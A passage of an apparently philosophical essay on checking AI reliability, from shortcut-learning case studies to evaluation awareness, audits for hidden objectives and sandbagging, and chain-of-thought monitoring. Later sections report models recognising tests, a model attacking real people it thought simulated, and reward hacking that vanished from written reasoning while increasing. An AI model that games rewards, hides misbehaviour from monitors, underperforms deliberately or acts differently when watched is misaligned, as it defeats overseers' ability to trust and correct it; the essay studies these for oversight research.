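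The drop might have occurred because the networks were too complex, or because the images in scientific articles showed unusually clear cases of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, and then counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained in both tests, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

Saliency maps suggested what the shortcuts were. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also features that radiologists don't normally use to look for COVID-19: the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the markers that show which side of the patient is which. DeGrave and colleagues also trained separate networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, but they often changed the side markers and borders too.

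They then tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the swap multiplied the classifier's odds of COVID-19 by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in the log-odds). When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four raised the odds by more.

DeGrave and colleagues became suspicious because they knew how the classifier was built, and tests on images from other hospitals confirmed that something was wrong. To interpret the saliency maps, they needed to know what radiologists look for. Calculating a saliency map requires access to the network, but the map only estimates how much each pixel affects the output. The networks that redrew the X-rays learned from the two sets of images, not from the classifier. Even averaging all the images in each collection revealed the differences in markers and borders.

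DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such systems without explainable AI, meaning tools like these maps. Their evidence supports a slightly different requirement, that someone should find out what a classifier depends on. The maps helped suggest what to swap, but the swap provided stronger evidence and required no information about the network's interior.

The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, because the positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published them. But networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the other dataset. Knowing where data come from can help people who judge a model from outside to suspect a problem, but it can also falsely reassure them.

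The other result is that some shortcuts work in more than one place. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and moving the shoulders to the top of one negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. A network that relied on position would therefore keep some of its accuracy in a new hospital, and a trial there would make it look better than it was. DeGrave and colleagues think only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

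They proposed collecting and processing X-rays in the same way for infected and uninfected patients, and having networks grade visible signs of disease. The later paper *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also focuses on the data. It describes networks trained to respond to a single known difference between images, such as sharpness. These networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This is encouraging, but such a network can reveal only a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

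*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of models fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic. The paper names shortcuts as a major reason. Its software examines a collection of X-rays before anyone trains a model on it and selects images for people to check.

### Proteins with altered binding sites

Drug developers want to know where a small molecule, called a ligand, will attach to a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether such programs had learned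 the physics of binding or only patterns in known examples.

Masters and colleagues began with the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the enzyme help to hold it. The researchers altered the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. In one version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what attracts ATP to the site. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the site. In a reversed version, each new amino acid differed greatly from the old one in size and polarity.

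All four programs tested on these proteins still put ATP in its usual place when the site was stripped. When the site was full or reversed, some programs moved ATP a little, but their predictions still favoured the original site. In several predictions, atoms overlapped in physically impossible ways.

The programs' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised it. But three of the four behaved the same way with another enzyme, MEK1, which was not in their training data. Masters and colleagues then altered the sites in 285 proteins with ligands and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. High confidence scores did not reliably separate good predictions from bad ones.

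So far the case fits the claim that people who understand the phenomenon can choose the right perturbations. But experts can be wrong about how a perturbation should change the answer, so Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with physics-based simulations. In the simulations, the probability of finding ATP was 61 per cent in the unaltered site, 42 per cent in the stripped site, and zero in the full and reversed sites. A program that leaves ATP in the stripped site is therefore not clearly wrong.

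A test with glucose shows the same difficulty. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to the sugar one at a time, making it bulkier and less able to form the bonds that hold it in its enzyme. One program, Chai-1, moved the sugar away after the first addition, which they describe as the expected response. But in their own simulations the sugar was still bound 81 per cent of the time after one addition and 6 per cent after two, which suggests that Chai-1 moved it too early. They report simulations for CDK2 and the glucose enzyme but not for the 285 other proteins, so some of the apparent failures there, especially with stripped sites, may not be failures.

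Masters and colleagues attribute the fault to the programs' design. Most of these programs look up related proteins and use their sequences and structures as inputs. Masters and colleagues think it very likely that altering a few of a protein's amino acids leaves the search results unchanged, so the program receives almost the same information and gives almost the same answer. Withholding the related proteins and checking whether the ligand moves would test this directly.

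A chemist can't use this explanation to decide which predictions to distrust. Masters and colleagues compared protein families, the number of similar training examples, and the properties of binding sites and ligands, but found no clear way to distinguish the proteins on which AlphaFold 3 failed. They recommend following up important predictions with physics-based calculations or experiments, which would protect users without identifying where the program goes wrong.

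How much the fault matters depends on what the model is used for. Chemists often change a ligand by a few atoms, so the glucose test is close to normal use, but few would fill a binding site with 11 phenylalanines. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites earlier work in which structures from the older AlphaFold 2 did worse than experimental ones at reproducing known ligand positions, but about as well in searches for new ligands. For the newer programs, *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports continuing concern that benchmark scores are high partly because test cases resemble the training data.

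### A weather model trained without the strongest storms

FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the world's weather in six-hour steps. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

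Strong cyclones have very low pressure at the centre, so Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a dataset of the same size by keeping the strong storms and removing other samples at random. They also made two more datasets, each lacking strong storms in only one ocean. They trained five networks on each of the five datasets, including the full one.

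They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Networks trained on the full data, or on the data with random removals, forecast the storms' strength fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. Networks trained without strong storms failed badly, with forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals. In ERA5, the pressure in a Category 5 storm falls below 970. If a forecast began when a storm was already very strong, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

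The usual scores did not reveal the failure. The failing networks predicted global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as accurately as the other networks did. Emergency planners would have received a forecast of a moderate hurricane with no sign that it was unreliable.

Sun and colleagues knew where to look because they had removed the strong storms from the training data themselves. In ordinary use, a developer could check the strongest storm in the training data, and a meteorologist could say whether a stronger one is possible. Together they would have good reason to worry, but they would not know whether the network could extrapolate. Sun and colleagues answered that question for FourCastNet by retraining it. Networks trained on an equally small dataset that included strong storms did well, so the missing storms must have caused the failure.

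Checking whether the forecasts obeyed the laws of physics would not have revealed the failure. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the forces that push it outwards as it circles. Forecasts from both the failing and the successful networks departed from this balance near the storm's centre.

It was also hard to predict where the networks would work. Networks trained without strong storms in the Atlantic or the western Pacific still had some success with Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other oceans. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, since the inputs implicitly contain information about location. It would therefore have been too cautious to trust the networks only in oceans where they had been trained on strong storms. Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although many had equally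 low pressure, so pressure alone would have been too permissive a test. Meteorologists can explain the result, because tropical cyclones work alike in different oceans and differently from storms outside the tropics, but it took an experiment to show that the networks' success followed this distinction.

Sun and colleagues suggest adding strong storms simulated by physics-based models to the training data, but they did not test this. They studied only FourCastNet, which takes less computing power to train than its successors. They expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because they learn in a similar way.

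### Two seasons of AI hurricane forecasts

In June 2025, a month after Sun and colleagues published their study, Google DeepMind began releasing live forecasts from an AI model designed for cyclones. The US National Hurricane Center already had a way to judge it. During a storm, the center's forecasters predict its position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season, the center compares these forecasts, and those of the models it uses, with a careful reconstruction of each storm. It calculates skill as

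skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A model has negative skill if it does worse than the baseline, a simple forecast based on the record of past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 2025, the first year the center used AI models in live forecasting. The DeepMind model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and better than them from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. It was the best single model for wind speed in the Atlantic, where it roughly matched the official forecasts at most lead times.

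DeepMind's model extended its lead in predicting storm paths in 2026. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures up to 6 September, in which the model's five-day errors were up to 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts. Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that, three days ahead, DeepMind's forecasts predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while two leading physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

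Forecasters adopted the model before they understood how it worked. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the National Hurricane Center tested AI models thoroughly before using them for operational decisions and learned their strengths and weaknesses from experience. He also wants forecasters to understand why a model produces a particular answer, and says that research on this is continuing.

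The model's live forecasts cover only two seasons. The 2025 comparison includes just 11 Atlantic storms, because the model was not available for the first two, and successive forecasts of the same storm are far from independent. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) also reports tests on storms from 2023 to 2025. The researchers fixed the model's design before these tests, and for each test year they trained it only on earlier years. For 2023 and 2024, its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system.

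Forecasters could also compare the model with others that work differently. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of physics-based models were often more correlated with one another than with this model's errors. Adding it to the average of models that forecasters consult reduced path errors by 28 per cent. The two kinds of model give partly independent evidence, much as Hacking's two kinds of microscope do, and forecasters can measure the correlations from forecasts alone.

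The same record exposed a fault in the European weather centre's AI model. The model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but Lowry reports that its skill at predicting wind speed was essentially negative. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction to the model's output, which had cut the error to a third in developers' tests on the 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to single forecasts, not to the large sets of forecasts that professionals prefer.

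Alet and colleagues explain that many AI weather models underestimate the strength of storms because the global weather data used to train them divide the world into squares about 28 kilometres wide, which are too coarse to record a cyclone's strongest winds. They added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to their own model's training data. Its wind forecasts three days ahead were then 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a leading physics-based hurricane model. To make this improvement, they needed to understand how people measure storms and what the usual training data lacked.

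AI weather forecasting still has this problem. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several models on 178 cyclones. For about 90 per cent of the 2025 storms they scored, a related DeepMind model, FGN, predicted the path better than the leading physics-based system did. But the peak winds on its weather maps were too weak, even though developers had trained it further on data with stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues say their results show forecasting skill but don't identify the physical mechanisms the models have learned.

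Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. The results do not contradict Sun and colleagues, because DeepMind trained the model on a database that includes many very strong storms. The three Category 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic in 2025 were rare, but not unprecedented. Forecasters have good reason to trust the model on storms like those in the record, but much less evidence of how it would perform on a storm stronger than any before it. If such a storm has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any season, the chance of seeing at least one over two seasons is only about 2 per cent.

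Meteorology helps to show which parts of a model's record are likely to hold beyond the cases tested. Sun and colleagues note that a cyclone's path depends largely on large-scale winds, which are not rare even when the cyclone is. This explains why their networks predicted paths well despite their other failures. A forecaster who knows this can reasonably trust an AI model's forecast of an unprecedented storm's path more than its forecast of the storm's wind speed.

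### Which knowledge exposed the failures

The table compares the four cases and the European model's weak winds.

| Case | Reason to look for a fault | What revealed it | How people explained it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and husky | Researchers planted it | Two chosen mistakes | Varying the input with LIME | None tried |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Construction: a separate source for each diagnosis | Images from other hospitals | Saliency maps, redrawn images, swapped markers | Better data, proposed |
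| Altered binding sites | Phenomenon: the physics of binding | Altered proteins and physics simulations | Construction: the programs' inputs | Physics-based checks, proposed |
| Weather model without strong storms | Researchers planted it | Forecasts of 20 Category 5 storms | Retraining on other data | Artificial storms, proposed |
| Weak winds in the European model | Routine checking of forecasts | Observed storms | Construction: coarse data | Corrected output, tested on 2025 storms |

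In these cases, people suspected a fault because of the training data or what they knew about the phenomenon, and confirmed it by comparing the model's outputs with something else. Nobody followed a trained model's computation from input to output. Saliency maps come closest to that kind of insight, but DeGrave and colleagues relied on swapped markers to confirm what the maps suggested. Wu and Zhang's critics needed only the photographs and knowledge of criminology.

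The cases therefore count against the moderate version of the objection if it means that people can't recognise failures in new conditions without insight into how a model works. The ordinary tests did not cover new hospitals, altered proteins or unprecedented storms. But showing that a model fails somewhere is easier than establishing everywhere it works. DeGrave and colleagues could not say which other hospitals could safely use their networks, and Masters and colleagues could not say which proteins AlphaFold 3 would get wrong. The cases leave the objection mostly unanswered on the range of application, where it was always strongest.

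These cases are also a poor sample of failures. Researchers planted two of the faults, so those two are little evidence of how anyone would find a fault nobody knew about. More seriously, a failure that nobody has found can't appear in the table. Suppose 100 models have hidden faults, and testers could find 50 of them from outside but would have to look inside the model to find the other 50. If testers only work from outside and find 40, every fault on record will have been found without insight, even though half of all the faults require it. Tools for studying a network's computation are also fairly new, so their small role in these cases is weak evidence about how useful they could be.

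Some faults do escape notice for a long time, as the chest pain pattern in the pneumonia data did for about two decades.

Planted faults offer a partial check, because researchers know what there is to find. In the husky study, 15 of the 27 students failed to name snow as a factor when they saw only the classifier's answers, although they had studied machine learning and two of the ten answers were clear evidence of it. More of them would presumably have missed a fault that caused no visible mistakes.

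## Checking systems more capable than their overseers

In every case so far, somebody could find the right answer or come close. Meteorologists measured the storms after they had passed, and chemists could at least simulate what ATP would do in an altered enzyme. Such checks are harder once a system is more capable in the subject than the people who judge it.

The reply that domain knowledge is enough depends on the judge knowing what the answer should be, or how it should change. Suppose a doctor gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question right 90 per cent of the time and an AI system gets it right 99 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 10.8 per cent of questions, made up of 9.9 per cent where only the system is right and 0.9 per cent where only the doctor is. A doctor who treated every disagreement as a fault in the system would be mistaken eleven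 times out of twelve.

Sampling has a different weakness, because its error bounds no longer hold if a system can recognise a test and behaves differently in it.

A system can raise one of these problems without the other. A program that predicts protein shapes may do so better than any biochemist but have no way of noticing that it is being tested. A chatbot may recognize a test even when a child could grade its answers.

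### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, so it matters little how much more capable the system is than its overseers. Examples appeared in mathematics in late 2026.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis concerns how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions, each involving three of *n* variables that can be true or false. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps.

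A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered. Here o(*n*) is a quantity that grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough formulas the algorithm takes less time than 2^(δ*n*), whatever the value of δ.

Both refutations come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Anyone can run the kernel or write another one, without knowing anything about the model that wrote the proof, including whether it is usually right.

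A short calculation shows why. Let π be the share of a system's attempted proofs that are correct, and *f* the share of incorrect ones that the checker accepts by mistake. If the checker accepts every correct proof, then

P(correct | accepted) = π / (π + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose only 1 per cent of a system's attempted proofs are correct. If human referees miss the error in 5 per cent of bad proofs, an accepted proof has only a 17 per cent chance of being correct. If a proof checker misses the error in one in a million bad proofs, the chance rises to 99.99 per cent. With a good enough checker, an accepted proof is therefore very likely to be correct even if the system that produced it is usually wrong.

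No one has to understand the proof, either. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text that people understand in part. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved another result, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, in early November, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it. Those experts can use its ideas elsewhere, but mathematicians have about as good a reason to believe the result in Anthropic's paper, which they only partly understand.

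These cases count against the view that justified belief always requires insight into the system that produced the answer. But they support computational reliabilism less than they seem to, because the justification comes from Lean's reliability, not the AI's. If the same model gave medical advice, its checked proofs would be little reason to follow that advice.

Lean also can't determine whether a formal statement expresses what people meant, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. For example, the refutation needs one program that works quickly for every *n*. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote that for every *n* there is a program that works quickly. That is trivially true, because there are only finitely many distinct formulas with *n* variables, and a program could contain a table of all the answers. Lean would accept a proof of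 this statement, but the proof would have no bearing on the hypothesis.

The computer scientist Stefan Szeider looked for problems of this kind. He reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, although its bound on the running time is weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. He also worked out when OpenAI's algorithm begins to do something cleverer than trying every combination. For the version that achieves the paper's main bound, this happens only with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a formula. In Parker's terms, the result is adequate for showing that the hypothesis is false but useless for an engineer who hopes to solve practical problems faster, and the proof checker has no information about either purpose.

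Public descriptions can also go beyond what a proof establishes. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* covers another Lean-checked result, about the equations that describe moving fluids. The published proof shows that a smooth fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. This is narrower than what OpenAI had announced. Anyone can check the proof, but a reader who had only heard the announcement would have believed something slightly different.

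If 2 per cent of formal statements failed to express what mathematicians meant, no proof checker could make them more than 98 per cent confident in the intended claim. So experts still have to read the definitions and the statement, which is much less work than reading the proof. In practice they may put off reading either. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of another theorem in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that before he examined OpenAI's proof of the stronger version, he presumed it was correct, partly because there was supposedly a Lean formalisation.

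### Answers with no such check

Very few questions have answers that a program can check in this way. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, 2023) suggests a way to find errors when nobody can say whether an answer is right. A judge may still know how two answers ought to be related. If a model's answers violate that relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

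"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests for contradictions in models' chess evaluations, forecasts and legal decisions. A strong chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record cannot do. A model acting as a judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's criminal record.

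These checks extend the earlier rule for perturbations to questions whose answers the judge doesn't know. A beginner who can't evaluate a chess position can still see that one board is a mirror image of another. Domain knowledge therefore remains useful even when the system is far more capable than its judges, though they need a different and more basic kind.

Consistency checks can show that a model is unreliable, but not that it is reliable. Suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions whose answers should match, and 80 pairs don't. Each mismatched pair contains a wrong answer, so at least 80 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 4 per cent. The true rate could be much higher, because two matching answers can both be wrong. Classifier B, which relied on the ward marker, would give the same answer if an X-ray were rotated or brightened. Similarly, a forecaster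 who gives every event a probability of 50 per cent always satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent.

Consistency can still be a good indicator if it tends to go with accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, the trader can sell a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect 1.20 dollars, and pay out at most one dollar. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. People could therefore rank forecasters before knowing any outcomes, but only because someone had already found the correlation on similar questions with known outcomes. Nobody can check for the correlation if the true answers never become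 known, and training a model to be consistent might weaken it.

A more aggressive search exposed a serious weakness in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. KataGo plays better than any human, so human experts can't reliably say which of its moves are mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, typically over a large group of stones that formed a ring, and did not play well in general. Human experts learned the method from these games and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

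An ordinary sample of KataGo's games would probably not have revealed this, since the positions almost never arise unless an opponent aims for them. The searchers did not need to understand how the network evaluated a position, but they did have more than ordinary access, because their program could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. A search for failures also needs some way to recognise them, and here the rules of Go determined who had won. A program that searched for bad advice on economic policy would have no comparable rules for identifying it.

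Repairing the weakness was harder than finding it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including further training on the dangerous positions and a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent, and most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. The developers could tell which games had gone wrong but not what general mistake the network was making. Better insight into how the network worked might have helped them, though nobody has shown that it would.

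### When a system can recognise a test

An image classifier tested in a hospital has no information about whether an X-ray comes from a test set. Today's language models get much more context, and their outputs often mention it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, describes findings by AISI and others. In 96 per cent of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

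That number alone doesn't establish how misleading the tests are. A model that is suspicious all the time, in tests and in real use alike, would behave the same way in both. To see what matters, let *w* be the share of test cases that a model treats as tests, and *v* the share of real cases that it treats as tests. Let *r*ₜ be how often it misbehaves when it treats a case as a test, and *r*ᵤ how often it does so otherwise. If nothing else about the cases affects its behaviour, then

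misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in tests = (*w* − *v*)(*r*ᵤ − *r*ₜ)

Suppose a model classifies 96 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real cases as tests, and misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of the cases it classifies as tests and 2 per cent of the others. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.18 per cent, while the rate in use would be about 1.8 per cent, ten times as high. Running more tests would only make them more confident of the wrong figure. The two rates would match if the model classified the same share of tests and real cases as tests, or if it misbehaved equally often whether or not it classified a case as a test.

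So there are two ways to be safe. Testers can make their tests so realistic that the model can't tell them from real use, or developers can train the model to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Behaving the same in this way is called evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 contains a good deal about how often the model recognises tests but almost nothing about how this changes its behaviour. In terms of the formula, the company has reported something like *w* but not the second bracket.

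Anthropic's figures come partly from looking inside the model, because a model can recognise that it is in a test without writing that down. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test recognition were connected with a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but this counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Neither figure is comparable with AISI's 96 per cent, because considering that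 it might be in a test is different from acting on that possibility.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of computer security skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the situation and ran it many times. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

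This result complicates the picture of a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. A model that does something harmful because it believes that nothing is real will look worse in the test than a model that believes otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues want evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence rather than dismiss it, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that acts on this belief in a test can also do so in use.

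A reliabilist could respond by sampling the model's behaviour in real use rather than in the laboratory, so that nobody has to make a test look real. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly recommends continuing to test before release but relying more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Sampling real use removes the difference between test and use, but it exposes some users to failures before anyone knows how common they are. The problem of checking also remains, because a sample of 2,000 real conversations is informative only if someone can tell which of them went wrong.

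### What auditors gain from more access

Hospitals and governments often rely on outside auditors, and companies decide how much those auditors may see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, auditors can only give a system inputs and look at its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine its parameters and internal activity, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which is roughly the knowledge of construction discussed in earlier sections.

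Casper and colleagues think that black-box auditors are likely to miss important failures. There are too many possible inputs to test, and the failures they find are a poor guide to how the system would handle other inputs. The auditors can't study a system's parts separately, so they may not notice, for example, that a filter is hiding the faults of the model behind it. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs can mislead them. Even when they discover a failure, they can say little about how to correct it.

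White-box access would help with each of these, but much of the help does not come from understanding the model. An auditor with the parameters can calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most, and so find failures much faster than by trial and error. An auditor can also retrain a model briefly to see whether it has abilities it did not show. Both methods use access to the model's internals to make behavioural tests more informative. Durán could accept them without conceding step 3, the claim that judging a test's relevance requires knowing something about what the model computes. Casper and colleagues make a strong case for access, but this does not establish that auditors need insight.

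The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished version of a model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It also cites models' ability to recognize tests, and the fact that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Apollo tests models for AI companies and would benefit commercially from this arrangement, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that.

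*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on how much access helps. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden objective. During training, a separate program called a reward model scores a language model's answers, and such programs have quirks. The researchers invented a set of quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the language model about them through made-up documents. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

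Four teams who did not know this tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The successful teams used methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning.

The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show that some teams succeeded because of insight into how the model works. Those teams had both the parameters and the data, and the data contained documents that described the quirks. A team with the data alone might have done as well. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one-in-four chance of being that team.

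Later experiments have given less support to examining models' internals. In December 2025, AISI published *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, in which one team prepared several models, some of which deliberately underperformed. Another team tried ten methods of identifying the underperforming models but could not do so reliably. Methods that examined the models' internals showed some promise but also raised false alarms. A little extra training was the most dependable way to bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

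Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that generated many varied questions for the model. Some tools worked well by themselves but did not help the agent, apparently because it used their output poorly.

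This is better evidence than four teams can supply, and it contradicts the idea that auditors always gain most from insight into how a model works. But the researchers planted every behaviour, and all of them could appear in ordinary conversation if someone asked the right question, so good questions are bound to do well at finding them. A behaviour that appears only when a model classifies its situation as real use would be a harder and more relevant test, because auditors can't easily create that condition by asking more questions.

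### Written reasoning as an indicator

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and reading it looks like an easy way to gain insight into how they work. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor this reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, because it lets people oversee the reasoning instead of relying on actions and outputs alone. The related paper *Monitoring Monitorability* adds that asking a model follow-up questions makes monitoring more effective.

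But written reasoning is itself an output, and may not match the computation it describes. In one harmless case, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added numbers by carrying digits when it had used a different method. So written reasoning is best treated like any other reliability indicator, whose value people have to establish by testing.

That value can fall quickly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released product, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became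 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model produced 1,000 hacks in some period at the start of the run. If the 26 per cent figure is a fair measure of hacking as a whole, the model would have produced 1,260 in a similar period at the end. The hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 800, while those it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 460. Anyone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was largely solved.

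In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, such words stayed about as frequent. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A judge who had only the written reasoning could not have discovered the change, but two kinds of outside knowledge would have helped. One is that training had penalised the text. A judge who knew this fact about how the model was made would have had a reason to distrust the text's reassuring appearance, even without knowing anything about what the model computed. The other is an independent check on the solutions, which is how Google could tell that the hacking had continued. The case is a warning about one particular indicator, and it supports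 Durán's view that people should expect to revise their indicators. It is also a reason not to wait for errors to prompt the revision, because this indicator looked better as the behaviour got worse.

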